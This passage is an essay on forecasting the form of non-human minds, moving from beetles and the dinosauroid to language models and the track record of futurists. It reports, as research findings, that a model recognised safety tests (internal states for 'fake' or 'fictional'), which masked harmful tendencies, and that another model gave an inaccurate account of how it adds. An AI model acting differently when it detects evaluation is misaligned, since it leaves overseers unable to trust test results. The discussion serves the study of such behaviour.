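The decline of the control populations suggests why. Suppose one beetle lays half as many eggs as she could, while another lays the normal number and eats some of her neighbours' eggs. Both reduce the population, but the first leaves fewer descendants, while the second gets a meal and removes some of her offspring's competitors. Selection within groups therefore works against restraint and may favour cannibalism. When a biologist also selects small groups, cannibalism can succeed under both kinds of selection.

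In Wade's experiment, the beetles evolved several traits that kept their numbers down. One was cannibalism, which most people would have rejected before properly considering it. Wade also found changes in fertility, development time and body weight, and a change in fertility is at least the sort of thing Wynne-Edwards had in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others therefore oversimplify a little when they retell the experiment as a story in which biologists expected restraint and got cannibalism instead.

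The mistake was fairly subtle, because a forecaster could make it without believing that beetles think like people, or that natural selection thinks at all. The forecaster only had to search for solutions in the usual human way, which leaves out the repugnant ones, and then assume that selection would produce the same solution. Someone who knew only about the group selection could have predicted that the populations would get smaller, but predicting how they would shrink required knowing what each option would do to an individual beetle's fitness.

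### The dinosauroid

In 1981 the palaeontologist Dale Russell and the taxidermist Ron Séguin unveiled a life-size model of an intelligent dinosaur. They based it on *Stenonychosaurus*, a two-legged predator of about 40 kilograms that lived in Alberta 76 million years ago. It had a large brain for a dinosaur and large eyes that probably faced partly forwards, and Russell thought it might have been able to press one finger against the others.

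To compare brains across animals of different sizes, biologists often use the encephalisation quotient. Russell and Séguin (1982), in *Reconstructions of the Small Cretaceous Theropod Stenonychosaurus inequalis and a Hypothetical Dinosauroid*, used a version based on mammals:

expected brain weight = 0.12 × (body weight)^(2/3), with both weights in grams

encephalisation quotient = actual brain weight / expected brain weight.

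A 45-kilogram mammal would be expected to have a brain of about 152 grams. One estimate gives *Stenonychosaurus* that body weight and a 37-gram brain, so its quotient was 37/152, or about 0.24. Other estimates of its weight and brain size give quotients up to 0.34. The human quotient is about 7.5, so a 40-kilogram animal would need a brain of roughly a kilogram to match it.

Russell had earlier drawn a curve of the highest known quotient at each point in the last 600 million years. Humans are on this curve, and *Stenonychosaurus* came close to it in its own time. He and Séguin asked what its descendants might have looked like if they had escaped extinction and followed the curve for another 76 million years to a human level. They then worked out a body to go with the brain:

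1. A much larger brain makes the head heavy. People find it easier to carry heavy loads on their heads than in their arms, so a vertical neck probably supports such a head more efficiently than a horizontal one.
2. Once brains reach about the level of the great apes, using tools becomes a major advantage, and an upright body is better for throwing things and applying force to tools.
3. An upright creature can lose its tail, and human legs suit upright walking, so the model has legs of human proportions and walks on flat feet.
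4. Tools replace claws as weapons.
5. A pelvis wide enough for large-headed young makes walking less efficient, and eggs would make this problem worse, so the young are born live and the model has a navel.

They called the result the dinosauroid. It stood 1.35 metres tall, with an estimated quotient of 7.1. It had scaly skin, three fingers on each hand, a toothless mouth and vertical pupils, but otherwise looked very much like a small person.

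Russell and Séguin asked whether the dinosauroid's resemblance to humans might reflect bias, and answered "Perhaps". In their defence, they pointed out that unrelated animals often evolve similar shapes, as sharks and porpoises did, and invited colleagues to propose other solutions. National Geographic's *Troodon sapiens?* reports that Russell later described the dinosauroid as a thought experiment. It is fair to judge it as a conditional forecast of the body that would evolve given the assumed brain.

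The palaeontologist Darren Naish, in *Dinosauroids revisited, revisited*, calls the dinosauroid "too human-like" and thinks its designers might as well have taken a picture of an early human and made it more reptilian. As far as anyone knows, the humanoid shape has evolved only once, so we can't tell whether it suits large-brained animals particularly well or is just what we inherited from our ancestors. Gregory Paul and Thomas Holtz, who both study predatory dinosaurs, argued that a clever descendant would probably have kept a horizontal body and a long tail. Russell and Séguin briefly considered shifting the body's weight backwards to balance the head, with ligaments to hold the neck, before choosing the human arrangement.

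Even if each of the five steps had a 70 per cent chance of being right, given that the earlier steps were right, the chance that all five were right would be only about 17 per cent. Several steps probably have less than a 70 per cent chance, because humans are the main example supporting them.

In *Art, Anatomy, and the Stars*, Naish and Tattersdill (2021) found some evidence in Russell's letters of what he believed. In 1984 he wrote that the human form might be "a target that is easy for natural selection to hit". They also report that complete hands found later don't fit the idea that *Stenonychosaurus* had an opposable finger, which had been one of the reasons for choosing it. Other people who imagined clever dinosaurs at about the same time reached different answers. John McLoughlin's 1984 version had a long tail and wasn't humanoid.

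The brain-size trend is a curve of maximum values. It connects the record holders at different times, which mostly belong to different lineages, so it doesn't show that any one lineage will move along it. Russell and Séguin noted that *Stenonychosaurus* had about the same quotient as an opossum or a bustard. The lineages of those living animals had the same 76 million years to evolve and never came near the human level. The curve also ends with humans because they have the highest quotient on it, so anyone who follows it to the present will arrive at a human-sized brain, whichever animal they start with.

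Birds are theropods, so some small relatives of *Stenonychosaurus* survived the extinction. Crows and parrots are among the most intelligent of their living descendants. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs and use them to pull insects out of holes, with a beak instead of hands and a brain that weighs less than 10 grams. Flying animals have to stay light, so we can't infer from crows what a 40-kilogram predator on the ground would have become. But crows show that a theropod can evolve to make tools without a human posture, human hands or a one-kilogram brain.

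## Forecasts of artificial minds compared with the systems that were built

Forecasts of artificial minds can be compared with the systems engineers later built, unlike Russell and Séguin's predictions about the dinosauroid, such as its posture. Douglas Hofstadter in 1979, Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 and Robin Hanson in 2016 made unusually clear claims about what form such minds would take, rather than when they would arrive.

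### Chess without general intelligence

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether any chess program would ever be able to beat everyone. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes his speculation that programs might do so, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence" and as temperamental as people. Such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

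IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 without any general intelligence. It considered each legal move, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on for six or more steps, then played the move that led to the best-scoring position. According to The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), it could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, or about 59 billion in three minutes. Kasparov could consider only a few dozen in that time.

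Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, wrote his review after an earlier match, in which Kasparov beat Deep Blue. He noted that the program couldn't even answer "What is checkmate?" Yet he thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak. Kasparov's later defeat weakened that example. Davis had allowed for such a defeat, and argued that a reasoner who can think abstractly would still be far more adaptable than one who can't.

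Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* reports Hofstadter's view that we learn nothing from Deep Blue about how people play chess. This is a fair complaint about the research, but his forecast of what a winning program would be like was wrong. Every chess champion he knew of had general intelligence, so he assumed it was required. Deep Blue did the same job by a different method, as a honeybee swarm does when it chooses a home.

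More recent systems have nearly reversed his forecast. Language models can discuss poetry at length, but many of them are bad at chess. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. None of them beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

A 2025 ranking on the competition site Kaggle gave higher figures. Models played at least 40 games against each opponent, using only text. Chessdom (2025) reports that the best, OpenAI's o3, had an estimated human rating of 1686, and the runner-up, Grok, 1395. Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851. By the formula given earlier, a player rated 1686 would score about one point in 800 games against him. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says that specialised chess engines would beat every leading language model "without a doubt".

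Newer models may play better, and a model that can run other software could start a chess engine, though the engine would then be choosing the moves. Even so, few people who can explain the rules and openings of chess as fluently as these models would lose to an opponent who moves at random.

### People and petunias

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia. People and petunias share an ancestor, and the cells of both still make their fuel with ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. Two AI systems need not share anything like that. Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to ask what "AIs" will do, because the word covers almost the whole space of possible minds.

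He also used a counting argument. About 2 to the power of a trillion minds could be specified in a trillion bits, so a claim that all of them do something has that many chances to be false, while the claim that at least one does it has that many chances to be true. This is a good reason to distrust universal claims about minds, but we can't use it to predict which minds will be built, because engineers build what they know how to build and copy what has worked recently rather than picking designs at random.

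The word "might" makes Yudkowsky's claim very hard to refute. Alignment Forum's *Mind Design Space* (2009) is more definite. It lists standard emotions, standard senses and speaking a language as traits that any random human has but that we can't expect of "a random alien or AI". The AI systems that millions of people now use speak human languages because developers trained them on human writing. That doesn't contradict the page, but it shows that we can learn little about the AIs people will choose to build from a claim about random ones.

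Whether the petunia comparison holds depends on which two systems we compare. Deep Blue and a chatbot have little in common beyond running on computer chips. Deep Blue searched through chess positions using a scoring rule that engineers worked out, while a chatbot predicts text using billions of numbers set during training. Two chatbots from rival companies are much more alike. They usually share the transformer network design, a training method, and much of the same training text.

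### Hanson's emulated brains

Hanson expected engineers to reach human-level AI by copying brains. An emulation, or "em", would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person does. He described a society of ems in *The Age of Em*. On the book's web page, Hanson (2016) says only that "many think" the first truly smart robots will be ems. But his blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish* says the book's basic premise is that ems will come before human-level AI of the usual kind, even if ems take many centuries.

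Hanson expected ems, or emulations of human brains, to be ready before the usual AI methods reached human level, for two main reasons. He thought that at past rates of progress, those methods would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield of AI. He also remembered earlier AI demonstrations that had seemed just as impressive in their day as the latest ones. After GPT-3 appeared, he still thought ems "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first, as he wrote in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*

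The forecast that brain emulation would arrive before human-level AI is still unresolved, because people disagree about whether any AI system has reached human level, but it looks wrong so far. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram is not yet a working emulation. Language models already do a wide range of intellectual work.

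Hanson counted statistical methods as part of the usual approach to AI, which he compared with ems, or emulations of human brains. Language models therefore belong to the usual approach, but in conversation they seem much more like ems than like Deep Blue. They talk like people because developers trained them on human writing, whereas an em would do so because engineers had copied a person's brain.

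### Why human-like talk is weak evidence

This difference in origin affects what we can infer from the talk. Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Jeremy Pober explain why with an account of mimicry. Gopher snakes shake their tails in dry brush, which makes them sound like rattlesnakes. A rattlesnake's rattle is a reliable sign of venom. A gopher snake makes the sound because other animals react as they would to a rattlesnake, whether or not the gopher snake has any venom. Once we know gopher snakes are around, a rattling sound is weaker evidence of venom.

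Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that language models are mimics in much the same way. In the first stage of training, developers adjust a model until its output closely matches human text. If a person writes that Sacramento is the capital of California, we can normally infer that the person knows it. A model produces the sentence because people have written sentences like it, and would still produce it if the capital were elsewhere but the texts were the same.

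The argument from mimicry has two qualifications. After training models to imitate human text, developers reward them for correct answers and successful actions, so current systems are not pure mimics. A mimic can also have the trait it imitates, and a network might become good at imitating people by acquiring internal states like theirs. The argument therefore removes the most obvious reason for thinking that language models have human-like minds, but it doesn't show that they lack them.

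A plea for life would be much better evidence of fear if it came from an alien that had never encountered humans than if it came from a system that learned from human writing. Suppose that each has a 10 per cent chance of being able to feel fear, and that if it can, it would plead 90 per cent of the time when threatened. An alien without fear might plead only 1 per cent of the time, so a plea would raise the probability that it feels fear to 91 per cent. A system that learned from human writing might plead 80 per cent of the time without fear, so a plea would raise the probability to only 11 per cent.

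### Similar representations in separate networks

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by looking inside the systems. A neural network turns each input, such as a picture of a dog, into a long list of numbers called a representation. The numbers in two networks don't correspond one to one, but researchers can check whether inputs that have similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

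In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one learned from images and another from text, because both are approximating the same reality. If that is right, people should be able to predict a good deal about how any capable mind will represent the world.

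One way to measure the likeness between two networks is to count shared neighbours. If the three inputs closest to "dog" are "wolf", "fox" and "cat" in one network, and "wolf", "cat" and "horse" in the other, the networks share two of the three, so "dog" scores 2/3. The networks' overall score is the average over all inputs. With 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours each, unrelated networks would score about 1 per cent by chance. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities.

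*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenged the evidence for convergence. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), it showed that network size and the way researchers combine results from different layers can both inflate similarity scores. If researchers keep the best match among all pairs of layers, one from each network, two 20-layer networks give them 400 chances of a high score and two 80-layer networks give them 6,400, so bigger networks may look more alike even if they aren't.

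To estimate how high the scores would be by chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, so that "dog" in one network might line up with "teapot" in the other. After they corrected for chance, CKA and similar measures showed little increase in similarity with network size, but neighbour counts still rose. Larger networks increasingly agree about which things are close together, but not about how close they are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match over many layers can remove a real trend, so the networks' overall patterns might still be converging.

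Networks can also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random, untrained connections had a CKA similarity score of 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. This suggests that much of the likeness comes from the shared transformer design. Gröger and colleagues criticised CKA, though, so the exact figures may not mean much.

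Shared training text is another possible reason. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of the four models tested reliably grouped concepts from the same topic, but only one reliably grouped disguised synonyms. We would expect roughly this pattern if the models had mostly learned which words appear together.

Much of the similarity between the networks looks more like what biologists call parallelism than convergence. The networks have similar designs and training data, as *Anolis* lizards on different islands have similar genes. The networks' similarity is therefore weak evidence that a mind with a different origin would represent the world as they do.

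Brains are a better test because their origin is very different. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared 630 vision and language models with brain scans of people looking at photographs, and reported systematic similarities. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that the vision models most similar to the brain were also more similar to each other and tended to perform better on new data. However, the models varied widely even in how well they matched a single brain region.

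This is some of the best evidence that a shared problem, in this case seeing the same world, leads to similar solutions. But people took the photographs, mostly of things that interest people, and often supplied the captions and labels that the models learned from, so the examples differ from those a bat or an octopus would have chosen.

### A workspace inside a language model

A second likeness is more surprising because nobody designed it. According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised systems without our awareness. A few items at a time enter a shared "workspace", where other systems can use them for speech, reasoning and planning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked for a similar workspace in language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5.

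They began with one feature of the human workspace, which is that people can put its contents into words. At each layer ℓ and each position t in a text, the model's state is a list of numbers, h. The researchers calculated how a small change in that list would affect the model's final layer at the same position or a later one, t′, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in final h at t′) / (change in h at layer ℓ and position t).

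Multiplying an internal state by J, then applying the model's own method for turning states into words, gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model produce. J is averaged across contexts because a state might be linked to a word in only one of them. The researchers call the states found this way the J-space.

The researchers had searched for states that the model could report, so the surprising results concern what else these states do. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes several of the experiments. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7, though the model wrote neither. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". The model then identified the language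 as French and the country's old currency as the franc, but it continued writing in Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space states left most basic abilities intact and mainly damaged flexible reasoning.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped to develop the workspace theory of the brain, so their comparison is worth setting out.

| Feature | Human brain | Claude's J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all processing | A small part | Less than 10 per cent of the variation in any layer |
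| Capacity | Three or four items, on most estimates | About 25 word-sized concepts, perhaps six coherent ideas |
| Entry | Sudden and all-or-nothing | Some signs of this, but the evidence is incomplete |
| How information spreads | Loops of neurons that keep a signal going | One pass through successive layers for each piece of text |
| Physical basis | Probably neurons with long-distance connections | Patterns in the same units that carry everything else |

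Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark but warn against drawing close parallels with the human mind, because Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its own past. They are not fully independent reviewers. Anthropic says in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that it invited the commentaries, and the two neuroscientists exchanged ideas with one of the paper's authors while the work was still changing. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

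Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space arose in training because it is useful for flexible planning. If so, forecasters have some reason to expect a workspace in other minds that plan, including alien ones. But the J-space may instead come from the training text, which was written by people who have workspaces and mostly write about thoughts they are aware of having. A network that learned to predict such text might reproduce a workspace without needing it for planning. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, so they could easily have missed a structure with no human counterpart.

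### How Claude adds two numbers

Language models can also solve a familiar problem in an unfamiliar way. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens.

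Someone who had only the model's explanation would have misunderstood how it adds. We would expect a mimic to give that explanation, because people who write about addition describe carrying the 1.

But people also give false accounts of their own thinking. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly replace the option a person chose with one they rejected, and many people then explain why they chose it. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the model's false account of how it adds may be a similar failure of introspection. The way the model adds is therefore better evidence that it thinks differently from people than its false explanation is.

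### What an observer could have learned from evolution

None of this shows what a more capable system would want. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address that question in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with an analogy to human evolution. In the analogy, an observer watches our ancestors before they have any technology, knowing that natural selection favours whatever spreads an animal's genes. The observer might predict that humans will one day use their intelligence to have as many descendants as possible and to eat the most nourishing food available.

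Selection instead gave humans desires that had usually led to those results in the past. A taste for sugar, salt and fat led our ancestors to energy-rich food, and a desire for sex led to children. Once people could satisfy these desires in new ways, they invented ice cream, then sweeteners with almost no calories, and contraception. The observer could not have deduced any of this from what selection favours. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we are in the same position with AI. Developers know what they reward in training, but they can't deduce from this what the resulting system will want once it has many more options. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that few of the things it might want are compatible with our survival.

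The example supports only the narrower conclusion that the details were unpredictable. The observer would have been wrong about sweeteners but right to predict the rough outline, in which humans like rich food, want sex and usually care for their children.

Critics also think training is too different from evolution for the analogy to work. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution acts on genes, which specify how a brain learns but not what it learns. The human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to describe the roughly 100 trillion connections in a brain. Training, by contrast, directly adjusts the connections a network uses. Pope therefore thinks training is more like the learning a person does in a lifetime, and people's upbringing often shapes their values in roughly the intended direction. Others point out that evolution had no foresight,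 whereas developers can examine a model and train it again if they dislike what they find.

The workspace study contains evidence for both sides. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement vanished when the researchers removed the corresponding states from the J-space. Developers can apparently read and reshape some of what guides a model's behaviour, which was never possible in evolution. But in safety tests, the J-space sometimes contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers suppressed those states, the model could show harmful tendencies it had not shown before, so a developer who looked only at the original test results would have been too confident in its safety.

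So knowing the aim of training is not enough to predict a system's desires. People who forecast AI have more information than the imaginary observer had, but they can't tell how much more it helps by looking at current systems. For most of human history, the desire for sweetness led people to nourishing food, and nobody could have seen it lead them to sweet food without nourishment until someone invented a sweetener. Good behaviour from today's models is similarly limited evidence of what more powerful ones would do.

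### One family of young systems

Dietrich and colleagues point out that human-like intelligence has been an explicit goal of AI research from the start. Alan Turing's test of 1950 was whether a machine could imitate a person, and in 1961 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described their General Problem Solver as "a program that simulates human thought". Since developers aimed for human-like systems and then trained them on human records, we should expect some resemblance to humans, whatever minds in general are like.

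Systems that learn without human examples provide a cleaner test. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind introduced in 2017, was given only the rules of chess and became one of the strongest players in the world by playing against itself. Researchers later found that its network had learned to represent many concepts that human players use, such as king safety. The rules of chess seem to make those concepts useful to almost any strong player. Still, chess is a narrow domain that people invented, and the researchers had chosen which concepts to look for.

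The systems are also very new. The transformer dates from 2017, and nearly all the studies described here are less than two years old. A biologist who could examine only a few closely related animals, all born in the same decade, would not generalize from them to all animals. The designs of these systems and the way they learn may both change. Schwitzgebel and Pober note that their argument would not apply to a system trained mainly through direct contact with the world instead of human text. If such a system still sorted the world into our categories and used something like a workspace to think, that would be much stronger evidence that other minds do too.

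## How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

Hofstadter, Yudkowsky and Hanson made too few checkable claims about artificial minds for us to judge how far to trust forecasts in general. Forecasters in biology, world politics and technology have left a longer record. Almost all of it covers a century or less, but it gives some idea of which forecasts come true and why others fail.

### Biological predictions that came true

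In January 1862 Charles Darwin received some orchids from Madagascar. One of them, *Angraecum sesquipedale*, keeps its nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly 12 inches long. Darwin reasoned that the insect that carried the orchid's pollen had to be able to reach the nectar, so he predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a tongue 10 to 11 inches long. In 1867 Alfred Russel Wallace added that it would be a hawkmoth, since he had measured one from South America with a tongue of more than 9 inches. Walter Rothschild and Karl Jordan described the moth in 1903 and named it *praedicta*, though nobody recorded it feeding from the orchid until 1992.

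Darwin thought the moths' tongues and the orchids' nectar tubes had grown longer in response to each other. The biologist Lutz Wasserthal later suggested that moths evolved long tongues to keep their distance from spiders hiding in flowers, and that the orchids adapted to moths that already had them. Darwin's prediction didn't depend on which history was right, because he only needed to know that something was pollinating the orchid in his own day.

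In the 1970s the entomologist Richard Alexander gave lectures on why no mammal seemed to live as termites do, in colonies where a few individuals breed and the rest work. He said such a mammal would be a tropical rodent living in a burrow that it could enlarge and that kept out most predators, and eating large tubers that it could reach without going outside. In 1976 a mammal specialist in his audience, Terry Vaughan, told him that this was a good description of the naked mole-rat. Jennifer Jarvis, who had kept the animals for years, reported in 1981 that only one female in a colony normally breeds. Zoologists had named the species in 1842, so Alexander predicted its social life, not its existence. He was also somewhat lucky, since his reasoning didn't guarantee that any mammal lived this way.

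Each February, advisers to the World Health Organization forecast which influenza strains will spread the next northern winter and choose the strains for the vaccine. They choose this early because manufacturers need several months to make it. In 2014, a changed form of the H3N2 virus spread after they had chosen, and the vaccine reduced Americans' risk of seeing a doctor with flu by only about 19 per cent. In 2025, a new H3N2 branch called subclade K also spread too late for the advisers to take it into account.

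Better methods may help. In 2025 researchers at MIT described a machine-learning system, VaxSeer, that would have chosen a better-matched H3N2 strain than the advisers did in nine of ten past seasons. That test used old data, and forecasting a future winter is harder. But in 2021 Pierre Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a mutation would take over was how common it already was, as we would expect if chance largely decided the outcome.

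Darwin and Alexander each knew the niche in some detail and could infer the animal from it in a step or two. Other people could then check whether the animal existed. Flu forecasters also know the niche, but they have to predict which of many competing variants will become dominant, so their task is closer to predicting which Cambrian lineages would survive than to predicting that something will pollinate an orchid. The moth and mole-rat predictions are also famous because they came true. Nobody has a list of the equally clever predictions that failed, so these cases show that such forecasts can succeed, but not how often.

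### Nuclear weapons and national borders

A fairer test would record everyone's forecasts in advance and score all of them. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test for forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. In 1988 Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with at least one test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question, and whether particular countries would lose territory to a secession or change their borders with a neighbour. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

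The researchers used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

(f − x)²,

where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50 per cent earns 0.25.

| Question | Changed within 25 years | Experts' mean score | Other forecasters' mean score | Added error per year |
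|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared nuclear weapons | 5 of 42 cases | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders and secession | 9 of 40 cases | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

The experts on nuclear weapons clearly did better than the other forecasters, who were also well educated, but the experts on borders did not. Error grew 2.5 times as fast on border questions as on nuclear questions.

The nuclear experts were mainly better at judging which countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Both groups were well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 20 per cent chance happened about 20 per cent of the time. But someone who gave every country on the list a 12 per cent chance would also have been well calibrated over 25 years, without indicating which countries to watch. When the experts gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per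 cent for the other group. In 1997, one forecaster worried most about South Asia and North Korea, and thought North Korea was five to ten years from having a nuclear weapon. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

Those three countries also show how little evidence there is. The five nuclear changes in the table are only three separate changes, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both the 1988 and the 1997 lists. Even those three are not independent, because Pakistan tested its weapons within weeks of India's tests and partly in response to them.

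Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They had only 4 nuclear experts in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and 9 experts on borders. They identified experts by asking people about their own careers. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so someone who thought the chance was 3 per cent had to say 0 or 10, and 65 per cent of all the answers were 0. Most importantly, the researchers concede that they favoured the forecasters by deliberately choosing things that change slowly, and the period also turned out to be calm.

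Even so, the forecasters had some skill. At 25 years, the nuclear experts scored about 0.05. A forecaster who knew in advance that 12 per cent of the cases would change, and gave every case a 12 per cent chance, would have got a worse score of about 0.10. The researchers suggest that experts did better on weapons than on borders because scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands what makes a border move. A long education in a subject may not help much if the subject has few stable regularities.

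The study could also observe only one run of history, a problem biologists know well. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the probability of a nuclear war within 25 years at 11 per cent, while the others put it at 18. There was no such war, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 on the question against 0.73 for the others. The experts may have judged the danger well, or everyone may have been lucky, and we can't rerun the years from 1997 to 2022 to find out.

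### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Scoring decades-old forecasts is quicker than waiting to score new ones. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried this for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and found he could learn very little from it.

Many old forecasts were too vague to be right or wrong. One from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate "reliable" meant. Another from the same year was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov by then but couldn't answer a question about chess, so the forecast was true if playing chess well takes a high IQ and probably false otherwise.

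Precise forecasts can also be difficult to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the researchers who tried to score it found figures only for other years and had to guess. Another 1980 forecast, that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, was easy to check. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, and whether the forecast counts as a success depends on how close the forecaster claimed to be.

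Forecasters seldom said how confident they were, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good result for someone who gave each a 50 per cent chance, but a poor one for someone who gave each 90 per cent. Muehlhauser also found that he usually had nothing to compare the forecasts with, such as guesses by ordinary educated people or a simple continuation of the trend, so he couldn't tell how hard they had been to get right. Many forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy, because nobody planned to check. Where one method seemed to work better than another, the studies were rarely designed to show why.

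Forecasts of distant minds tend to have all these faults. Russell, to his credit, described the dinosauroid in unusual detail, but he gave no probability for any part of it, and nobody asked zoologists for a rival guess before they saw the model.

### The dispute over futurists

Two groups of people have nevertheless tried to score the futurists of the past, and have come to very different conclusions.

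Karnofsky wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* in response to critics who say that past thinkers predicted the future so badly that we shouldn't take today's predictions about AI seriously. He commissioned a small firm, Arb Research, to score predictions from the nonfiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Because these writers are famous for their stories, he hoped to avoid picking people who were famous for having been right. The table gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The last two columns show how much the results depend on how unclear cases are treated.

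| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out unclear cases | Right, counting unclear cases as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens. But he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Of the Heinlein predictions that the scorers rated as difficult, 1 was right and 16 were wrong. Karnofsky thought the three's combined record was mediocre but far from hopeless. Leech (2022), who worked on the scoring, similarly wrote in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the predictions "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

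The programmer Dan Luu disagrees. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and read their predictions strictly as written. He counted 4 of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 59 predictions as correct, or 7 per cent. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent, and the business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10 per cent, the best on the list. Several others made predictions too vague or too distant to score.

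Luu thinks Karnofsky and Arb were too generous. They left near misses out of the percentages, but he would count them as misses. He also found passages marked as correct that he wouldn't call predictions, including one where Asimov only asks a series of questions about computers in sport. But even if every unclear case in the table counted as a failure, the three writers would still score well above Luu's futurists. The rest of the gap must come from the choice of people and from how strictly each side read the remaining predictions.

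Both sides discuss Kurzweil, but they summarise the same set of ratings differently. Volunteers had rated 105 predictions he made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from true to false. Karnofsky relied on a 2020 assessment that added up all the ratings. By that count, 52 per cent were "false", and false or weakly false ratings outnumbered favourable ones by almost three to one. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, because the volunteers had skipped many predictions. By this method, only 3 predictions came out as true and 32 as false, while most fell somewhere in between.

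Some disagreement over how to score predictions like these seems unavoidable. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model score the predictions in an article by Asimov, using much the same rules as Arb. The model and Arb gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions that both had picked out. Ten predictions is a tiny sample, but disagreement on three in ten could easily make a mediocre record look good or bad.

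A percentage of correct predictions also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Some of Heinlein's were easy, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel. The best record Luu discusses belongs to the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning all 23 of his bets, mostly by taking the safe side against people who had made rash predictions. The other accurate predictors Luu found knew one field very well, which fits the results for the nuclear experts. One of them, the programmer Steve Yegge, got about half of his nine predictions about computing right. However, Luu chose Yegge because he remembered him as a good predictor, so Yegge's success is weaker evidence than the failures of people Luu hadn't chosen.

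### From decades to billions of years

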